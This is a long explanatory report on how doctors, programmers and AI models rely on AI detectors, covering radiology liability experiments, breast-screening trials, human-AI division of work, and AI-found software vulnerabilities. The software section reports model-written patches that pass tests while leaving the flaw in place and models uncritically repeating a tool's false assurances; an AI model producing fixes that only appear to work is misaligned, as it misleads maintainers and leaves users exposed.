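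Ferrario keeps the concept of trust but treats it as a measurable property of reliance. All else being equal, the less someone checks a system while relying on it, the more they trust it. Ferrario imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who relies on his AI as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he also reads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. Bob therefore trusts the system less than his colleagues do, and takes more time.

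Reliance on a detector should be appropriate, avoid wasted effort, and result from what the system can actually do. In practice, a hospital has to decide how much checking a detector's record warrants, and it can study that without defining trust.

A doctor can't use this approach to decide who should give way in a particular disagreement. As Ferrario acknowledges, nobody knows at that moment which answer is right, and even well-founded reliance will sometimes lead to error. Researchers have not yet systematically tested this way of measuring trust.

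### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

When a doctor and a detector disagree and the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor took reasonable care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants blamed the radiologist more if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says a radiologist who misses something an AI correctly found could be worse off legally than if no AI had been involved.

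Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the abnormality too. They were also more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. In the experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. In the case, an AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave a blood-thinning drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

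| How the radiologist worked | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read it once without the AI and again with it | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The mistake and the harm were the same in both versions. The researchers didn't study what caused the difference. Participants may have seen the second reading as extra care, or given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion.

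Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results could help hospitals choose how their doctors work with AI. But the order that looks best to a jury isn't necessarily the most accurate. In the earlier experiment on who should judge first, overall performance differed little between the two orders.

Reading a short summary is also very different from sitting through a trial, where expert witnesses testify and jurors discuss the case before deciding. The percentages are therefore not a reliable forecast of verdicts, though the difference between the two groups is large.

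### Why hindsight favours the machine

All the radiologists in these experiments had made a mistake, and jurors in real trials see a similar selection of cases. Suppose radiologists dismiss 100 alarms, each with a 5.8% chance of being true. About 94 of the dismissals are right, and nobody sues over them. The other six may end up in court, where the jury sees that the radiologist dismissed a cancer the AI had flagged.

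Telling jurors the error rates can correct for this. A juror who learns that about 94 in 100 such alarms are false has less reason to think that any competent doctor would have acted on this one. But the effect presumably depends on the figures. If nine in ten alarms were true, telling jurors so could make the doctor look worse.

A fair standard would judge the decision by what the doctor could have known, whether or not the patient turned out to have cancer. By the 2% threshold, a radiologist who dismissed an alarm that still had a 3.8% chance of being true decided poorly, while a doctor who dismissed the 1.2% alarm after the operation decided well.

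### How liability changes the decision

Doctors who expect to be judged in hindsight may change what they do. If fear of a lawsuit makes a doctor treat missing a flagged problem as 100 times as bad as ordering a needless scan, rather than 50 times, the threshold for another scan falls from 2% to about 1%. The doctor will then order a scan for the patient who had the operation, despite good reason to think the alarm is false. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel this pressure.

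The same pressure can make a doctor defer to an all-clear. A radiologist who faintly suspects cancer on a scan that the AI cleared knows that jurors are more forgiving when the AI missed the cancer too.

Records can add to the pressure. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer might find an alarm the doctor dismissed years earlier. *Explainability matters*, a 2025 paper on liability rules, concludes that following the machine looks legally safer for the doctor. It also notes that suing the doctor may be simpler for a patient who can't easily prove that an opaque system was defective.

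Other legal pressures work in the opposite direction. American law generally protects doctors who follow the standard of care, meaning what competent doctors normally do. A legal analysis described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* therefore concludes that the legally safest way for doctors to use an AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors who did this would lose the benefit of a detector that finds what they miss.

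An experiment with 2,000 American adults, covered in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, suggests that this analysis is too pessimistic. Participants judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice about treatment. They considered the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care offered no similar protection. Following normal practice may therefore protect doctors less than they assume.

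Liability can also discourage doctors from consulting an AI at all. A 2024 US federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Using a mathematical model of such liability, Luan and colleagues show that doctors might use an AI less for patients in a group for which it is less accurate. A rule meant to protect those patients could therefore limit their access to the AI. In the model, heavier liability gives the developer more reason to improve accuracy for that group, and doctors' use of the AI recovers. The model does not draw on data about doctors' actual behavior.

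All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned about relying too much on AI, which could amount to negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

One argument for holding doctors fully responsible is that it will make them check more carefully. Liu and Wu tested this in an experiment published in July 2026, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly divided 96 Chinese physicians into four groups of 24 and gave each physician ten written cases. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could revise their answer if the two disagreed.

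| Responsibility in the experiment | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility cues triggered by disagreement with the AI | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference to the physicians' accuracy. Equal responsibility may have lowered it, though that result could be due to chance. Cues at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

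The equal-responsibility group and the group with cues revised their answers about equally often, and all four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the advice. The cues therefore seem to have affected which answers the physicians revised more than how many they revised. A good aid should do this, but the groups were small, the cases were written exercises, and nobody faced a real lawsuit. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start to ignore the cues if they saw them every day.

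### What courts and medical bodies have said

No court appears to have ruled yet on a doctor who overrode a detector's correct alarm. An older paper, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviews the law in the UK and Ireland and describes courts as reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable.

In most US states, the healthcare provider remains liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Anderson says hospitals and leading AI companies are in a standoff over who will answer for systems that act more independently. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance.

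Radiologists are divided on who is answerable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move some liability away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays for the other side's legal losses.

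In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Such data could include the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient. Under the AMA's proposal, organisations that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

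The AMA has a stake in this dispute because it represents doctors, who are now the most likely to be sued. Its underlying principle is still reasonable: responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Under that principle, a developer would be responsible if a detector had learned a shortcut that the developer should have found in testing, and a doctor would be responsible for ignoring a recent operation that explained an alarm.

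Responsibility is harder to assign when a radiologist looks carefully, sees nothing and dismisses an alarm about a cancer that no person could have seen. Whether the dismissal was reasonable depends on whether the radiologist knew how often such alarms are true and how little a normal-looking scan counts against them. The hospital is usually best placed to provide those figures. In *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Jayson interviews a researcher who says hospital administrators currently give doctors very little help with this and should track which AI advice proved useful.

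## How should the work be divided between expert and machine?

A hospital can spare radiologists some of these disagreements by changing who reads which scans and what happens after an alarm. It can use the same detector in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | What happens | Error it guards against | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The radiologist sees the detector's marks while reading | Overlooking a visible sign | Following a wrong mark, or missing a cancer that has no mark |
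| Second reader | The detector replaces one of two independent readers, and a person settles disagreements | One reader's lapse | Dismissing a true alarm when settling the disagreement |
| Safety net | The detector checks scans that radiologists have already passed as normal | A miss by every human reader | Extra false alarms |
| Triage | The detector's score determines how many people read a scan, or how soon | Spending scarce attention on the wrong scans | Giving too little attention to a cancer with a low score |
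| Selective automation | The detector decides the cases it is sure of, and people decide the rest | Overruling a detector that is right | A confident mistake that nobody checks |
| Gateway | An alarm leads straight to a different, more accurate test | Dismissing a true alarm because the scan looks normal | Needless tests |

The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in earlier experiments were mostly using the machine as an adviser. Using it as a safety net avoids this problem because radiologists finish reading before they see its output. A safety net can only add alarms, so it can't cause a miss unless radiologists read less carefully because they know it is there. It also can't remove a radiologist's false alarm, and every alarm it adds means more work. The hospital in Ningbo used PANDA in much this way, with its pancreatic team rechecking the scans PANDA flagged.

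The second-reader arrangement suits the many European screening programmes in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that this doubles the work even though the vast majority of mammograms are clear. If a detector replaces one of the two radiologists, the other still forms an independent opinion. But whoever settles a disagreement about a sign people can't see will find nothing at the marked spot, and may dismiss a true alarm. Second readers and safety nets therefore work best for signs people can recognise on a second look, while a gateway is better for signs nobody can see.

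### Triage in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more breast cancers with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

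In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a detector first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The detector also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much triage and advice each contributed.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading, or about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two. So only around one in ten mammograms still had two readers.

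| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Radiologists may have missed it, or it may have grown since. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and counting them helps to show whether a new method finds cancers that matter. A screening programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, but that would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

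### Did AI reduce interval cancers?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse than standard screening. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a margin of 20%, the largest increase in the rate of interval cancers they would accept. They would accept AI-supported screening only if they could rule out a rate more than 1.2 times the standard rate.

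The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.2, the trial narrowly met its goal. The 20% margin is a value judgement, because it would allow about 19 more interval cancers in a group of this size in exchange for saving radiologists time.

Lund University reports the ratio of 0.88 as 12% fewer interval cancers, which correctly describes the women in the trial. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* goes further and states that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial does not establish this, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The groups differed by 11 cancers, and with counts this small, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13.

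The interval cancers in the AI-supported group also included fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging because they all favour the AI-supported group, but each could be due to chance, and the three categories overlap.

The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 76 more. If all of these extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI-supported group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even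 an interval cancer ratio of 0.65 would mean only about 33 fewer.

Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may still have helped, but others may have been overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole increase, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

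MASAI's result is valuable to a hospital short of radiologists even if the true effect on interval cancers is zero, because the hospital could cut its reading by nearly half without recalling more healthy women. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram could not cut as much, because in MASAI at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### A larger trial in England

In November 2026 the EDITH trial began recruiting in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites in England. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), from Ghana's *New Statesman* newspaper, says the trial will test whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram.

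At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram during the trial. Xinhua, citing a Cambridge University statement, reports that the National Health Service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

A trial this large could settle questions that MASAI left open. If half of the women had AI-assisted reading, the other half had interval cancers at the rate MASAI found with standard reading, and AI prevented 12% of them, there would be about 616 interval cancers without AI and 542 with it. That difference of 74 is about twice what chance typically produces, so the researchers would have a reasonable prospect of detecting it. British women are screened every three years, which allows more time for interval cancers to appear and would make the comparison more precise.

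In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Letting another test decide

ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, tested an AI tool, AISmartDensity, as a gateway to MRI scans. The tool analysed the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists had already cleared, and flagged 4,555 of them (7.6%) as likely to have a hidden cancer. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that 1,315 of the flagged women joined the randomised part of the trial. Half were offered an MRI scan, and the others continued with ordinary screening.

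The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted late detections, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 4.8 late detections per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 in the other group. In groups of this size, that is about three women against 17. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the counts are too small to show whether the risk really fell fivefold. On these figures, offering MRI to about 47 flagged women prevented one late detection.

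Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed the 559 women who had an MRI scan after the AI flagged them, and reported interim results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

| Stage | Women | Share diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and scanned | 559 | 6.4% |
| MRI looked suspicious | 95 | 38% |
| Had a biopsy | 71 | 51% |

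Only 36 of the 559 women had a cancer diagnosis by then, so a doctor who took the flag as a diagnosis would have been wrong about 94% of the time. A doctor who looked at the mammogram again, saw nothing and dismissed the flag would usually have been right, but would have missed most of the 36 cancers. Doctors in the trial didn't have to choose between these responses, because the flag led to an MRI scan. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, but MRI works as well in dense breasts as in others.

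The gateway also suits AISmartDensity because the detector's score combines signs of cancer with the woman's underlying risk and the chance that her breast tissue is hiding a tumour. A flag based mainly on the last two would give a radiologist no suspicious spot to inspect.

A hospital would still have to trust the detector to decide who gets no MRI scan. The women it did not flag had just under three late detections per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate among flagged women without MRI. But there were about 55,000 unflagged women, so they would have had about 160 late detections. The 4,555 flagged women would have had about 120 if none had received an MRI and their risk had matched that of the flagged women in the trial. More than half of the late detections would therefore have been among unflagged women.

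### What ScreenTrustMRI leaves open

Nobody yet knows whether the extra scans save lives. Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to measure deaths from breast cancer. MRI found 36 cancers, but the MRI group had only about 14 fewer late detections than the other group. Ordinary screening would have caught some of the remaining cancers while they were still small, and some might never have caused harm. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a separate study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones.

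The count of late detections also seems to leave out cancers found by the extra MRI scan. Three of those had already spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours measured 17 millimetres or more, so counting them would add well over three late detections. Leaving them out is reasonable, because MRI found them sooner than the next mammogram would have, but it means the fivefold difference overstates how much MRI reduced the number of women with large or spreading cancers.

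Cost is also unsettled. Salim and colleagues estimated that each cancer found this way would cost about as much as one found by ordinary mammography, but Gudmundsson says cost-effectiveness still needs study. MRI also has downsides for the women. In the interim report, 35 had a biopsy that found no cancer, and another 24 had a suspicious spot that doctors could not biopsy and had to monitor.

The Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, compared flagged women who were offered MRI with flagged women who were not. It therefore shows that MRI helps the women this detector flags, but not that the detector selects women better than another method would. The main alternative is to select women by breast density, as the Dutch trial DENSE did. MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans in DENSE, compared with 64 in ScreenTrustMRI. Hall also reports that MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI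 and 4.1 in DENSE.

Those gaps are large enough to suggest that the detector is better at choosing which women to scan, but the trials took place in different countries and age groups. Researchers could test this directly by having both methods choose the same number of women from the same population and scanning all of them. Ideally, independent researchers would run that trial, because some of the ScreenTrustMRI researchers built AISmartDensity. The tool is not yet approved for clinical use.

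A cheaper second test might also be good enough. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes J-START, a Japanese trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% among women in their forties. A British trial described in *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* offered women with dense breasts one of three extra tests: a shortened MRI, an automated ultrasound or a mammogram with contrast dye. Salim and colleagues suggest having radiologists look again at the flagged mammograms before anyone orders an MRI. This would reduce the number of MRIs, but the radiologists would again miss any cancer with no visible sign on the mammogram.

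### When should the machine decide alone?

If a better test is unavailable or costs too much to use for every alarm, a hospital can still choose which cases people should decide. The experiment with 227 radiologists suggested that most cases should go to either the AI or the radiologist alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to work out which cases should go to each.

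Suppose an AI gives calibrated estimates of the probability, x, that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 90%, for example, it answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. At x = 20%, it answers "false" and is right 80% of the time.

The researchers then measure V(x), how often people are right when they see the AI's estimate x and make the decision themselves. The AI should decide alone wherever it would be right more often than V(x), and people should decide the rest. The researchers don't need to know why people go wrong, because V(x) includes the effects of overconfidence, distrust and reduced effort. From V(x), they can also predict how well many other arrangements would work without testing each one.

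This shortcut assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI presents it or which other cases they receive.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on 1,501 American adults in July 2024. Each participant judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia and earned 35 cents for each right answer. Participants could search the web and also saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading language model. The table shows estimates from this stage.

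| Probability shown that the statement is true | People right | AI right if it decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The crossover points were about 33% and 69%, so the best policy was to let people decide only the statements that fell between them. In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and four others with about 2,000 new participants.

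| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

If the AI had decided every statement alone, it would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI therefore did better than people alone, the AI alone, or people with the AI's advice.

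When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing people the AI's prediction raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A probability of 55%, for example, gives people very little information. But when people had to decide every statement, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. An organisation that insists on human decisions should therefore still show people the prediction, and showing it as one of three levels appears to work as well as giving an exact figure.

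Dividing the statements also saved time. Averaged over all the statements, people spent about 45 seconds on each when they decided everything with the AI's help. This fell to about 20 seconds when the AI decided the confident cases and showed people its predictions for the others, and to 16 seconds when it decided the confident cases but showed no predictions for the others.

A 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Alone, the model was right on 86.4% of the statements in a sample of 5,000. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the model's prediction, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as the 2024 participants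 did to GPT-4o's.

Sol may be better than those figures suggest. The researchers checked 20 statements where its answer differed from the official one, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

Breast screening could use a similar division. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study that used 30,724 past examinations to estimate what would happen if radiologists read only those a detector scored as high-risk. This would reduce human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. At MASAI's standard rate of about five cancers found per 1,000 women, about 14 cancers would be missed per 100,000 women. A programme might more than make up for these by using the saved time for difficult cases or extra scans, but the study could not test this because it used old images.

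### Objections to removing people

Some people will want a human to make every important decision, even if a machine would be more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may have this preference, so they also looked for the best policy without automation. In their experiment, having people decide everything with the AI's help was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best division of work. A patient might accept that loss of accuracy to get a doctor's judgement, but should know about it.

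The participants were also ordinary adults, and the task was hard for them. Without help, they were right 68.9% of the time, while someone who answered "true" to everything would have been right about 65% of the time. Specialists might beat a confident detector much more often than they did, particularly with access to a patient's history, so a hospital has good reason not to copy the 33% and 69% limits. It can still use the method by measuring V(x) for its own radiologists. If they do better than the detector even when it is confident, the method will assign those cases to them.

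The finding that predictions added little also applies only to predictions given as a bare probability, not to marks on a scan that a radiologist can quickly check. The researchers say their method may fail when people's information overlaps with the AI's, as it does when both examine the same image.

Accuracy is also the wrong goal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A detector that cleared every scan with a cancer risk below 33% would be right most of the time but miss many cancers. The method allows other goals, so a hospital could count a missed cancer as 50 times as bad as a needless scan. The detector could then clear a scan on its own only when the cancer risk was very low.

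The most serious objection is that nobody would notice if the detector's confident answers became wrong, for example after the hospital bought a new scanner. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the AI can be recalibrated as the data slowly change. But recalibration requires cases with known answers, and a hospital that never checks its automated cases will have few of them. It could have radiologists read a random sample of these cases, or order another test for them, though this would use up some of the time it had saved. Even then, a sudden change could do harm before enough results came back. Reading ordinary cases regularly might also help radiologists keep the skills they need when the detector fails.

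Selective automation also depends on people being able to help when the machine is unsure. The participants in the fact-checking experiment could look things up. But when a tool detects signs that radiologists can't see, a radiologist who receives its uncertain cases may have little to add except facts from the patient's history. The hospital may do better to send those patients for another test.

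## What changes when the alarm concerns software, a face or a piece of writing?

In medicine, checking an alarm often means ordering another test or waiting. A programmer can often check an alarm about a software flaw the same day by running the program. Police officers need evidence from outside the photograph to check a face match. A teacher whose software flags an essay as machine-written may have no decisive way to check it.

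### From false reports to real flaws

A vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker could use. A good vulnerability report includes a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault. If the program misbehaves when a maintainer runs the test, the fault is real, whether a person or a tool found it. The maintainer therefore hardly needs to trust the detector, but does need time to check the report.

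False alarms about software can take up a lot of time, as they did for the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data that is about 30 years old and built into phones, cars and televisions. During 2025 people flooded them with false vulnerability reports written by chatbots. Many of these people hoped for the reward that curl paid for real reports. LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports. Banning people failed because they opened new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

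Stenberg reports in *ignore the slop* and earlier posts that the false reports had almost disappeared by spring. About 15–16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. But reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and somebody had to verify each one, judge its importance and write a fix. In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover.

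Many of the flaws were real, even though people had reviewed and tested this code for decades. An October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first in three years that the project rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with the 188 they had published in the project's entire history up to early May.

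### What counts as a true alarm?

In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic runs for projects that sign up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of these alarms, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability, so the share that were true depends on which of the two counts as a true alarm. Running a reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but not whether an attacker could exploit the fault, which depends on how people use the program and on the guarantees in its documentation. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a minor problem a vulnerability, so the 11% is not strictly comparable with earlier rates.

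The completely wrong report had the problem backwards. A maintainer who trusted the detector and applied its suggested repair without checking it would have introduced the vulnerability the report described into curl.

Language models also tend to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's Claude models and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This matters because maintainers with a long queue use severity to decide what to look at first.

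### Why so few of the flaws are fixed

Anthropic has searched open-source software on a much larger scale, partly through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. The company publishes a running count of what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by a Claude model | 37,966 |
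| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

In its critical review *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The higher count of 629 includes every finding for which maintainers have released a repair, while the 217 includes only those the ledger lists as "fixed", according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

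Most of the 37,966 findings have never reached a maintainer. Of the 5,087 that have, maintainers have repaired about 12%, and some reports are recent. The low number of repairs is therefore only weak evidence that the findings are false, but it does show that finding flaws has become much faster than dealing with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck.

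The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about one in six, and Anthropic gave priority to those that seemed most serious. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate may not hold for the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

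VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and argues that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That probably explains some of the duplicates. But Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings duplicated others of its own, which is a result of poor sorting more than of delay.

Repairs are harder to check than alarms. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer can't assume that a repair is complete just because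 the input that first triggered the flaw no longer does.

### When the user is also an AI

Language models increasingly check code with help from other tools, much as a radiologist reads a scan with a detector's output in view. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models notice when the tool is wrong. They asked models from four companies to judge 916 pairs of short pieces of code, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The models also saw notes in the style of an automatic code analyser. Some notes were true, and others were false in a way that a careful reader of the code could discover.

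A false assurance was a claim that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a claim that an existing check was missing. The table shows how often one model, deepseek-chat, judged the code correctly.

| Code | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss vulnerabilities, but false alarms made it more accurate. When a note described a check as missing, the model usually looked for it and found it, but if the note described the check as present, the model often repeated this as fact and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms and only 28% of the false assurances.

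Liu and Gao then tried seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered the vulnerability detection rates of four of them, by 13–19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 model versions in the study. Breast-screening readers showed a similar weakness when they missed cancers that a detector had left unmarked.

The main cause seems to be that the model doesn't check the claims against the code. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, close to its 79% for false alarms. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified seemed to help at first, but the improvement was much smaller on new code and could have been due to chance. Checking every claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better, raising deepseek-chat's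 accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The notes were artificial, and the seven additional models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a modern coding agent may check more. But the result is still a warning for anyone who has one AI tool review another's work, because reassuring claims most need checking. A scan of curl with Mythos in May 2026 found a single vulnerability. The October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, most of which were presumably already in the code in May.

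### How a face search finds lookalikes

A face-matching system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. Police use it to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, with a gallery of mugshots or driving-licence photographs, and the system returns the most similar faces.

Wrong matches become more convincing as the gallery of faces grows. Suppose the system mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. If the culprit is not in the gallery, searching 1,000 people will produce a false match about once in 1,000 searches, while searching 10 million will produce about ten false matches every time. Many police searches also return a list of the closest candidates however low their scores, so officers can receive a lookalike even when nobody in the gallery is a good match.

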